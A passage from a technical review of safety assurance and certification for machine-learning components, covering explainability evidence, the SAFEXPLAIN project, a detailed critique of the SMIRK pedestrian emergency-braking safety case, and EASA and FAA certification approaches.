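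Other methods trace the cause to the training data. Jia and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a particular prediction. They were unsure whether to include patients who had come off the ventilator and needed it again within 48 hours. For one patient wrongly classified as ready to come off, three of the 15 most harmful examples came from this group, so the researchers excluded the whole group. This was a reasonable clue, but one wrong prediction is not enough to support a decision that affects every future patient.

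### An argument pattern for interpretability

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a GSN pattern for this part of a safety case. The pattern's top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The developer supports this claim by arguing that the explanations use the right method, have the right format and appear in the right context (the right time, setting and audience).

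The example below applies the pattern to the pedestrian detector, using invented evidence. Its top claim is that an independent assessor can tell, before release, whether the detector relies on zebra-crossing stripes.

| Part of the pattern | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Method: right type | The heat maps show which regions affect the detection of a person. | A written comparison of the available methods |
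| Method: faithful | The maps reflect what the network learned. | Weight-randomisation check; blind trial with planted faults |
| Right time | The assessor receives new maps after every retraining. | Release records, with the hash of each model |
| Right setting | The assessor can produce a map for any test image. | Access to the on-board model and the mapping tool |
| Right audience | The maps are for assessors and developers, and not for drivers. | List of users and their training |
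| Right format | The assessor can interpret the maps correctly. | Results of the same blind trial |

For the blind trial, the team trains 12 copies of the detector and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to plant a reliance on stripes. The assessor, who sees only the heat maps, sorts 11 of the 12 correctly. Someone guessing would do at least this well only 0.3% of the time. The trial supports the claim about stripes, but not a general claim that the assessor can find any shortcut.

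Even a complete argument of this kind does not show that the detector is safe. Suppose the real detector's maps highlight the stripes, and its detection rate falls from 99.5% to 93% on test images without stripes. The 93% rate is the evidence that the detector fails its requirement. The maps were useful because they prompted the test.

Ward and Habli's own example is the eye-disease system, in which one network draws a map of the retina and another turns the map into a diagnosis. They argue that this structure is transparent to clinicians because it follows how clinicians work, although nobody has interpreted either network. They also regard the explanation as faithful by definition, because the structure they describe is the system's actual structure. The explanation is faithful about the route the information takes, since the diagnosis depends on the map, but the second network could still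 use the map in a way that no clinician would.

### Do explanations help operators?

If the safety case relies on a person to catch the system's mistakes, the developer has to show that explanations make the person more likely to catch them. The results so far are mixed. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference.

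Some individual experiments have found a clear benefit from explanations. In 2024, Julian Senoner and colleagues asked factory workers to look for defects in electronic products and radiologists to look for lesions in chest X-rays. Everyone had help from an AI system, and some also saw heat maps. The maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 points among the radiologists.

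Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested what happens when the AI is wrong. In their 2023 experiment, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time. The researchers then showed them predictions from an accurate model or from a deliberately biased one, with or without heat maps:

| Model | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
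|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased model highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians. But showing the heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A safety case that relied on these clinicians to notice a faulty model would have been wrong.

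The results may differ because people can check what they see more easily in some tasks than in others. A factory worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether the part is cracked, but a doctor may not be able to judge the highlighted part of a lung. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found support for this in 2023, in five experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with the help of an AI system. Explanations reduced blind reliance on the system when they made its answers easier to check.

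The developer should therefore test operators with wrong outputs as well as right ones. An average over all outputs could hide the problem, because most outputs are right. Surveys of how much operators trust the explanations would not help either. EASA notes that an explanation that warns of a malfunction should not increase trust.

### Is explanation necessary?

Some engineers think certification will require explanations. EASA calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess". Vidot and colleagues think an authority may ask for explanations when the safety level is high, to make up for lost traceability.

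Current explanation methods don't restore the traceability that was lost. Traceability covers all of a program's code, whereas ten thousand heat maps describe the network's behaviour on only ten thousand images. EASA's position is easier to accept because its definition of explainability is so broad. A team could meet much of the guidance with monitors and recordings, which few people would object to.

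The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Jia and colleagues report her argument that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

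This objection is strong against simplified copies of a model but weaker against limited statements such as "without the source tag, the classifier no longer recognises this horse", which can be entirely true without replacing the model.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, but Jia and colleagues found a gap in their ventilator data. Their chosen network would correctly rank a patient who was ready above one who was not about 92% of the time, compared with 83% for logistic regression (a weighted sum) and 81% for a decision tree. They therefore kept the network, though they agree that an interpretable model is preferable when performance is similar. However, they compared it only with standard models, and a specialist might have built a better interpretable one. A simpler neural network in the same comparison reached only 78%, so choosing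 a neural network did not guarantee a better result.

Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to camera images, because a weighted sum of pixels cannot recognise a person. In 2021 Patrick Feifel, Frank Bonarens and Frank Köster tried to build interpretability into a pedestrian detector. During training, their network learns a reference point for each of several body parts. It then labels each region of the image by the closest reference point, so an engineer can see that the network has detected, say, a head and two legs. Feifel and colleagues reported competitive detection performance and proposed using the body parts in tests.

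However, the box that marks the pedestrian's position comes from a separate output that is not interpretable. If the braking software uses the box, the body parts explain an output that the car does not act on. The system could still use them as a cross-check and raise an alarm when the network reports a box but no body parts. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* proposes a similar role for interpretable monitors that verify a detector's pedestrian predictions.

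An interpretable model may not help its users catch mistakes, either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large error, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Others hold that tested performance is enough. The philosopher Alex John London argued this for medicine in 2019, noting that trials had shown aspirin worked and that doctors prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how. By this reasoning, an assessor should judge the detector by how often it misses people rather than by how it finds them.

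Relying on tests alone is reasonable when they can establish the required failure rate. But they cannot do so for the most demanding functions, and a test set with a hidden flaw can give a perfect score to a network that relies on the flaw. Explanations can reveal such flaws, so developers have good reason to use them to look for faults. Requiring them for certification is harder to justify until someone shows that systems with explanations fail less often. For end-to-end driving, where a single network turns camera images into driving commands, *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found few studies of the safety benefits of explanations.

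### SAFEXPLAIN

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's SAFEXPLAIN project, which ran from 2022 to 2025, tried to make explanation part of the system's design by using explanation methods from the start. HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* calls this approach "explainability by design". The project aimed to create deep-learning systems that comply with functional safety requirements while keeping their high performance, according to CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*.

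During operation, the project's software addresses whether to trust a prediction more than how the network made it. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* lists three problems that it tries to recognise:

- The input differs from the training data, as when a dog appears in front of a system trained only on people.
- The input looks familiar, but the network still cannot make a reliable prediction from it.
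- The input does not contain enough information, for example because objects overlap.

Recognising unreliable answers to familiar-looking inputs would catch cases that ordinary input monitors miss. The project also designed different architectures depending on whether the network only provides extra information, intervenes in managing safety, or carries out the safety function itself. CORDIS reports that outside organisations had assessed the development process positively by March 2024, which is not the same as approving a finished system.

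The project tried its methods on a spacecraft, a car and a train, and the space case has the clearest reported result. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes a simulation in which a spacecraft approaches a satellite and a network estimates the satellite's position and orientation from greyscale camera images. In a live demonstration in 2025, the team added sensor noise, delayed some frames and disturbed the model. The diagnostics detected every anomaly, while a separate safety module kept assessing whether docking was feasible.

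AIKO, the company that led this case, concludes that explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality", but the demonstration is too small to support that. AIKO does not give the number of anomalies, but even ten detections out of ten would show, with 95% confidence, only that the diagnostics miss fewer than 26% of them. The team also chose the anomalies itself. AIKO gives no false-alarm rate, although false alarms could interrupt a docking needlessly.

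SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes the car case, which runs in the CARLA driving simulator. One module detects lanes and objects, and another uses written rules to decide when to brake or warn of a collision. A supervision module monitors the quality of the perception, and a display shows detections and warnings as they happen. Engineers can read and trace the braking rules like any other code, but the perception that feeds them is still the weak point. The project's summary does not report how often the supervision module caught perception errors.

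For the rail case, AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) set out a plan to detect people and obstacles on the track and near the train doors, and to estimate their positions. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (July 2025) instead described the rail use of the project's core software as finding anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics. These are different safety functions with different hazards, and neither account gives a detection rate.

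## A complete safety case: pedestrian emergency braking

An earlier Swedish project disclosed much more than SAFEXPLAIN about its system, SMIRK, which brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. Markus Borg, Jens Henriksson, Kasper Socha and seven colleagues present its requirements, test results and full safety argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. RISE, the research institute that led the project, keeps the code in a public repository. The team believes this safety case was the first complete use of AMLAS by people who had not helped to write it.

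The team concluded that SMIRK's learned component met all its requirements. Its own figures show that the component missed one.

### The system and its hazards

SMIRK's radar watches for objects ahead. If the car would reach one in less than four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. When the network detects a pedestrian, a monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If these checks pass, the car brakes at full power.

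The team kept the ODD very small so that it could finish a safety case:

- A single-lane country road with clear markings and open fields
- Clear daytime weather, with the sun overhead and no dirt on the sensors
- A top speed of 70 km/h and no other traffic
- At most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h

A workshop identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may well die, but the driver is still in control and can brake. If SMIRK brakes for no reason, which the team calls "ghost braking", the result can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. This is why SMIRK does not brake in uncertain cases.

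### From one sentence to six numbers

The system has a single safety requirement, to brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". The team split it in two. The "if" half requires the component to identify pedestrians whenever the radar gives less than four seconds' warning. The "only if" half requires it to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. Six numerical requirements make these testable:

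| What the component must do | Limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians within 80 m | 93% accuracy | Avoid missed pedestrians |
| Limit misses within 50 m | At most 7% | Avoid missed pedestrians |
| Limit false positives within 80 m | At most 0.1% per image | Avoid ghost braking |
| Limit repeated misses within 80 m | No more than one miss in five consecutive images, in 99% of such sequences | Avoid losing sight of someone for too long |
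| Locate pedestrians within 80 m | Error of at most 50 cm | Tell whether the person is in the car's path |
| Process images fast enough | At least 10 a second | React in time to brake |

The kinds of requirement follow from the system requirement, but most of the numbers do not. The 93% comes from an illustrative example in AMLAS, and the team adapted most of the others from earlier research on pedestrian detection. The safety case does not connect a 7% miss rate to the number of people the car would hit.

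The distances are easier to defend. A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range. (If the pedestrian is running towards the car at 15 km/h, the radar's four-second warning comes at 94 metres, where the requirements do not yet apply.)

Four robustness requirements set no numerical targets of their own. One requires the component to identify pedestrians in any upright pose, which leaves out someone who has fallen or is sitting on the road. Neither the ODD nor the system requirement excludes such a person, so the component's specification is narrower than the system requirement it is meant to satisfy.

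### Eight simulated people

All the images come from a driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. Eight human figures each appear in 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928. In 560 of the 616, the figure crosses the road from either side, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, it moves along the road. Another 100 scenarios show plain grey shapes, for which the car must not brake. The camera took ten images a second from a stationary car.

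| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

No pedestrian appears in more than one dataset, so the detector cannot pass verification by memorising pedestrians from its training data. But the 208,884 images in the verification set show only three people, and any result for "women" is based on one woman in business clothes.

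The shapes are a weak test of ghost braking. The team's description of the hazard mentions animals, but the data contains none. Real footage has many background objects that are not pedestrians, whereas a simulator shows only what somebody has added. The team considers how to specify such negative examples an open question.

### The detector and the monitor

The detector is YOLOv5s, a small, widely used network with about 7.5 million parameters. The team trained it from scratch, which avoids the gap in the records that a pre-trained model would leave.

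The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. It was trained on the development images, so it should reconstruct similar pictures well and dissimilar ones badly. SMIRK rejects a detection when the average squared difference between the picture and its reconstruction exceeds 0.004.

When the team gave the autoencoder whole camera images, the background obscured the difference between a person and a cone. It worked better when given only the area around the detected object, stretched to a standard shape. It was still unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

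After the monitor rejects an object once, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter. If the object is a person, the monitor has caused the hazard that the detector is meant to prevent, and only the driver can stop the car.

### The results

Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that had not worked on the detector, ran the verification tests:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
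|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives within 80 m | At most 0.1% | **0.21%** | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | **2.3%** |

The two bold figures are outside their limits, so neither version meets every requirement. The component comfortably met the other two requirements. Its largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process.

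The team acknowledged that the detector alone produced too many false positives and relied on the monitor to remove them. About half were pyramids, and most of the rest were images of the boy in which the detector's box fitted him badly. The tests count a detection as correct only if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover. Braking for the boy would still be correct when the box fits badly, so the false-positive count includes harmless errors as well as the ones that cause ghost braking.

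Even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96.3% on the measure used for the 93% requirement, because the team divided the number of correct detections by the total number of images, including those with no pedestrian.

Dividing the misses by the number of images that do contain a pedestrian gives a clearer picture of the subgroups:

| Pedestrian | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor |
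|---|---|---|
| Closer than 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m away | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Running (at least 3 m/s) | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| At the edge of the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Woman | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Boy, all distances | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Boy, within 80 m | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The rows that give no distance include images from beyond 80 metres, where nearly all the misses are of the boy. The team attributes these misses to how few pixels he fills at that range. It recorded this weakness in the log of expected errors that AMLAS requires, along with the problems at the edge of the image and the monitor's poor performance at close range.

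Road workers are among the people most likely to be standing on a country road, but the team does not discuss the construction worker, who appears in its results only under "male pedestrians". The detector alone missed him in 54 images, while SMIRK with the monitor on missed him in 2,600. He accounts for 92% of the misses that the monitor added, all within 50 metres. This is probably because the autoencoder was trained on only three adults, none of them in work clothes.

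One rejection lasts for the whole encounter, so the team needs to know how many encounters include a rejection, which the image counts do not show. Retraining the monitor on pictures of construction workers might solve the problem, but the team would then need a different worker for the final test.

### One branch of the argument

The rule about repeated misses shows how the argument connects a claim to its evidence. From the top claim down, the branch runs:

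| Claim | Evidence or context |
|---|---|
| The component satisfies its safety requirements within the ODD. | System description, ODD, hazard analysis |
| The trained model satisfies those requirements. | The "if" and "only if" requirements; a formal inspection of the requirements document |
| The model identifies pedestrians when the radar gives less than four seconds' warning. | Separate arguments about the data and the training |
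| The model meets the performance requirements, including the five-image rule. | The list of numerical requirements |
| The model meets them on independent data. | Verification data; a log of who tested what, and how |
| The test results demonstrate this. | 3,499 of 152,090 sequences had two or more misses (2.3%) |

The requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to fail. The team's results table gives the limit as 3%, without explanation, and the team reports success against that figure. The component's failure rate is more than twice what the written requirement allows, so the higher-level claims that rely on this test result lose part of their support.

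This may be a copying error. A limit of 3% might be safe, since two misses in half a second matter less when braking can begin four seconds before impact. But someone would have to argue that, and changing the limit would mean changing the requirement.

### The braking tests

The team also tested the whole system in a moving car. The ranges it set for distance, speed, angle and appearance gave 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios, and it chose 25 meant to cover every pair of conditions. Another 13 scenarios used the grey shapes. The team then repeated the tests, randomly changing the numerical values by up to 10%.

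In testing, SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. In two of the original 25 pedestrian tests, the car still hit the pedestrian, once at 3.1 m/s and once at 16 m/s (58 km/h). Both count as passes because the tests only require SMIRK to start braking.

The team does not fully explain the faster collision. The pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which left about a second before impact. A car braking hard on dry asphalt would slow by several metres per second in that time, but this one slowed by only 0.01 m/s. The tests measure the delay between the radar's warning and the brakes, so they would not show whether the warning itself came late.

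The car's recorded speed is also outside the range set in the test plan in about half of the 25 tests. One test should have run at 15 to 20 m/s, but the recorded speed was 3.7 m/s. Until somebody checks the test scripts, a reviewer cannot rely on the claim that the tests cover every pair of conditions.

Even with perfect records, 25 successes would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 11% of encounters, assuming the scenarios are a random sample of the ODD. Four of the scenarios featured the construction worker, which is too few to reveal a problem that affects a few percent of encounters.

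### Traceability, robustness and explainability

Traceability is the strongest of the three. A grid shows which of the 19 data requirements support each of the 12 component requirements, scripts can regenerate all the images, and the repository records each change to the documents. However, the grid marks the five-image rule as unrelated to the data requirements, even though the result depended heavily on which people were in the data. The team also removed most of the information about which partner had done what, because the companies feared liability, so an assessor has to take the testers' independence largely on trust.

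Robustness here means coping with different people, poses, distances and speeds. Fog, darkness and dirty lenses are outside the ODD, and the automotive standard the team followed does not cover deliberate attacks. The team did not attempt formal proofs about the detector because it considered formal methods too immature for a network like YOLOv5.

The safety case makes almost no use of explainability. The team chose simple performance measures so that an assessor could follow the results, but neither network's outputs come with an explanation. One would have been useful in the case of the construction worker. The autoencoder's error is a sum over pixels, so developers could display where the reconstruction differs most from the original image. If the differences were concentrated on his clothes, they could change the clothes in the simulator and test again.

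### Limits of the case

SMIRK is a demonstrator, and no authority has approved it for road use. RISE states that nobody may ever use it in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only the problems that machine learning introduces. It assumes that the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for functional safety, and that somebody else has checked the software tools.

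The simulator adds the assumptions that every pedestrian has the same radar signature and that every shape does too. The team admits that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the braking tests. It expects the requirements to carry over to a real car better than the data and the deployment evidence would.

### Effort and lessons

The team does not report how many hours the safety case took. Vinnova's *SMILE III Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems* lists 6.1 million Swedish kronor of public money for the whole project, which ran from April 2020 to March 2022. Industry contributed an equal share, so the total was about 12 million kronor, which also covered developing SMIRK. The safety case needed all 34 items that AMLAS lists, even though it covered only one pedestrian on an empty road.

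AMLAS worked well alongside ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO 21448 kept the team focused on the whole system, while AMLAS specified the evidence for the learned component. The team could also start using both after building a prototype, which industry partners considered important.

Project members struggled with the idea that a detected pedestrian could count as a false positive, and the team recommends training everyone in the measures before relying on them. The team also had to agree on how to compare trained networks. YOLOv5 normally gives 90% of the weight to a score that rewards closely fitting boxes. The team replaced this with a simpler score that requires only an overlap of one half.

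Finding long-term hosting for the 185 gigabytes of images took lengthy negotiations. In *SMIRK*, Socha, Borg and Henriksson describe the training data as publicly available, but according to *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, AI Sweden offers access to its partners under a licence that forbids commercial use.

### Later additions

The main addition so far is more data. *PCICF* (2025), which presents a method for classifying pedestrian crossings, argues that scenes with one pedestrian do not represent what a car encounters at a city junction. Its MoreSMIRK data set adds 104 sequences in which up to three people cross from either side.

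A developer could not simply add these images to the existing safety case. They are 640 pixels wide, whereas SMIRK's are 752, and one of the data requirements calls for images in the format of the car's own camera. SMIRK also permanently ignores an object after rejecting it once, a rule that works only if there is one object in the scene. With three people on the road, the software would have to track which one it had rejected.

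The code has changed little. Ecosyste.ms' *smirk*, an index entry for the repository, lists version 0.99 from June 2022 and shows that the code had not been updated for more than two years.

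## What certification authorities and standards ask for

No authority ever had to decide whether SMIRK was safe enough. A manufacturer that wants to sell a product containing a trained network has to convince someone, and both the judge and the paperwork depend on the sector:

| Sector | Who accepts the evidence | What the applicant hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, Europe | EASA | Evidence against each applicable objective in EASA's concept paper |
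| Aircraft, United States | FAA | The kinds of evidence that the FAA and the applicant have agreed for that project |
| Cars | A type-approval authority in Europe; in the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars | Test results and safety documents, including the safety case that ISO 26262 requires |
| Railways, Europe | An independent safety assessor, then a national authority or the EU Agency for Railways | A safety case in the format of the standard EN 50129 |
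| Industrial machinery, EU | From 20 January 2027, an approved outside assessor called a notified body | Technical documentation, plus a sample product or access to the quality system |

### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA replaces the chain from requirement to code with learning assurance, which is all the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The finished network must also meet its requirements, generalise, and withstand changed inputs.

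EASA developed the idea in a joint study with Daedalean, which also introduced a W-shaped development cycle. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from system requirements to code and back up through the tests. A learned component needs two Vs, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as they appear in the draft joint standard ARP6983/ED-324:

1. Going down, engineers write the component's requirements, define its operating conditions, collect suitable data and train the network.
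2. Going up, they verify the trained network on independent data, while it is still on the development computers.
3. Going down again, they convert the network for the aircraft's computer, following the existing software and hardware standards.
4. Going up again, they check that the conversion has preserved the network's performance, and test the whole system against its requirements.

EASA's concept paper divides this work into numbered objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several from the second issue, published in March 2024:

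| Objective | What the applicant must do | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define the required quality of the data, such as complete coverage and correct labels, and check the data against it | Specifiability |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and validate the network on independent data that reflects real operation | Robustness |
| LM-03 | Identify the hardware and software used for training, and qualify them if the safety argument relies on them | Traceability |
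| LM-04 | Give quantified bounds on generalisation | Generalisation |
| LM-06 | Document every change between the trained and on-board networks, and show that none degrades its behaviour | Traceability |

LM-06 can be met, for example with the error budget for the helicopter weight estimator. LM-04 is much harder to meet for a large network because, as the MLEAP project found, the theoretical bounds are inconclusive for deep networks. Applicants typically combine theory with extensive testing, but for a camera network they will have to rely almost entirely on testing. More generally, Werner and colleagues observe that EASA sets objectives for concepts such as the component's ODD but has no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them.

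If explanations still leave the network's internal logic unclear, EASA expects additional safety measures to deal with the remaining risk. The applicant must also analyse the impact of any change to the on-board computer, because an earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

EASA can make the concept paper binding on a project through a special condition, an extra requirement for technology that the existing rules do not cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, mainly requires the applicant to comply with each applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper, so good test results alone would not satisfy it. EASA said the special condition was needed because the existing specifications did not adequately cover explainability and ethics.

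### Why the highest levels are closed

The number of objectives that apply depends on the component's assurance level and how much authority it has. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes three levels of AI. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 acts under a person's oversight, and Level 3 may operate with little or no human intervention.

Initially, EASA will not accept a learned component at assurance level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance methods. Developers cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. The runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied at level A would therefore be ineligible in Europe, however good its safety argument.

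The cut-off below level B also makes sense statistically. For large aircraft, regulators associate level C with failures that should happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours, and level B with failures a hundred times rarer. By the zero-failure rule, 100 aircraft flying ten hours a day could demonstrate the level C rate in 300 days. The level B rate would take them 82 years. (Authorities do not normally ask for this with conventional software, because they have more confidence in the process behind it.)

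### The proposed European rules

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. They would first apply to the parts of aviation that the EU AI Act singles out, and EASA could later extend them to others.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA on what organisations would have to do:

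- Define the operating domain and show that the training, validation and test data represent it.
- Keep the data traceable and the data sets independent of each other.
- Verify performance and robustness before use.
- Define measurable performance indicators for service, detect deviations from them, and keep records for investigators.

EASA would also limit how critical an AI system can be at first, and would allow retraining only offline, through a controlled change process.

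The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for aircraft if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, including ones whose failures the rest of the system can safely handle. EASA instead requires extra safeguards where understanding is incomplete, which seems more practical.

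The proposal is not yet law. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that comments closed in March and that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

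In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules or stored knowledge) and reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error from rewards, so developers have no labelled right answers against which to count its errors. A Level 3 system may also have no pilot present to notice a mistake. Much of the evidence for a Level 1 network depends on either labelled answers or a pilot, so the older objectives will need more than small adjustments. NPA 2025-07 covers only systems that assist people or work with them.

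Applicants can prepare for a first meeting before the rules are final. EASA advises other authorities to ask for the intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and in-service monitoring plan before they discuss an approval route. Its suggested questions include what the system should not be used for.

### Recommended Cruise Level

The FAA has started with individual projects, settling new questions through issue papers in which it and the applicant record how the project will comply with the rules. Its 2024 roadmap calls for using existing certification processes unless they are clearly inadequate, and for starting with low-risk functions.

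The main example is Recommended Cruise Level, the level D network from Collins Aerospace that advises pilots on altitude. It does the job of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. To begin the process, Collins sent the FAA a white paper on three subjects:

- The design of the network, its intended use and its ODD
- The training data, how Collins collected and selected it, and the tools and settings used in training
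- Test results showing that the network meets its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. Although the network was a small part of the software, the rigour required of it was not reduced.

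Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, conclude that the project shows existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms. But the issue paper approves only a way of showing compliance, and Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report that Collins has obtained approval for the equipment itself.

The cruise-level network is also unusually easy to assure, both because of its low level and because the conventional algorithm can supply the right answer for any input. Developers can therefore produce as many labelled test cases as they need. They have no such source of right answers for a network that finds runways or pedestrians in camera images.

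Other work supports using existing standards at the lower levels. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) argue in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that a low-criticality network can meet every objective of the current airborne standards if its developers make certain assumptions about the development process. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have shown compatibility with existing standards up to level C for a few applications, such as classifying runway signs. Standard verification methods are not enough above level C.

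### What the FAA wants to measure

The FAA has told industry that it wants requirements, and evidence from the deployed system, on six characteristics:

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the development data |
| Behaviour | What the network does inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) |
| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the error in use |
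| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the development data covers the valid inputs |

These characteristics would give developers something definite to test, but the definition of unintended behaviour is too narrow. Suppose a detector misses people with red umbrellas in ordinary daylight. The developers never intended this, but it happens inside the ODD, so it is intended behaviour under the FAA's definition. The fault would have to be found through the expected error, which is an average and can hide rare faults. The applicant would still need a separate search for hazardous behaviour, such as the one in the innocuity argument.

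### Waiting for the joint standard

Both authorities want a common standard to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. A committee that SAE International and EUROCAE formed in 2019 is drafting the candidate, ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

The committee has already missed a target of June 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE reported in August 2025 that the first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. Developers first carry out the usual safety assessment of the function, and they can use the draft standard only if the result is level C or lower.

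The draft introduces the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more trained models together with the processing that prepares their inputs and handles their outputs. Developers assure it as a single unit, which is sensible because the same network can give different answers if the software that crops or rescales its images changes.

The first issue of the standard leaves out information security and human factors. EUROCAE plans separate reports on both by the end of 2026, and reports on worked examples and reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027. A team that starts work when the standard appears will therefore have the objectives about six months before the worked examples.

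EASA is concerned about timing because it needs the draft for the European rules. The FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished network. That concern is justified, but the development records are still necessary, because test results mean little if the test images leaked into the training set.

### What the authorities have approved

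The first learned component with a significant safety role to be approved will probably be a system that warns pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, writes that systems that warn of a runway overrun will probably come first, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

Daedalean has two products of the second kind, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. Both use cameras to find nearby traffic. According to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025), Daedalean wants to certify them at level C, with the FAA and EASA each validating the other's work. In October 2025 the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wrote that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. EASA's September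 2026 summary of its AI work lists guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved products.

### Cars

Carmakers can choose from several standards that address different causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Developers following ISO 21448 look for "triggering conditions" such as low sun, reduce the risk from the ones they find, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard contains little guidance on how to train or verify a neural network.

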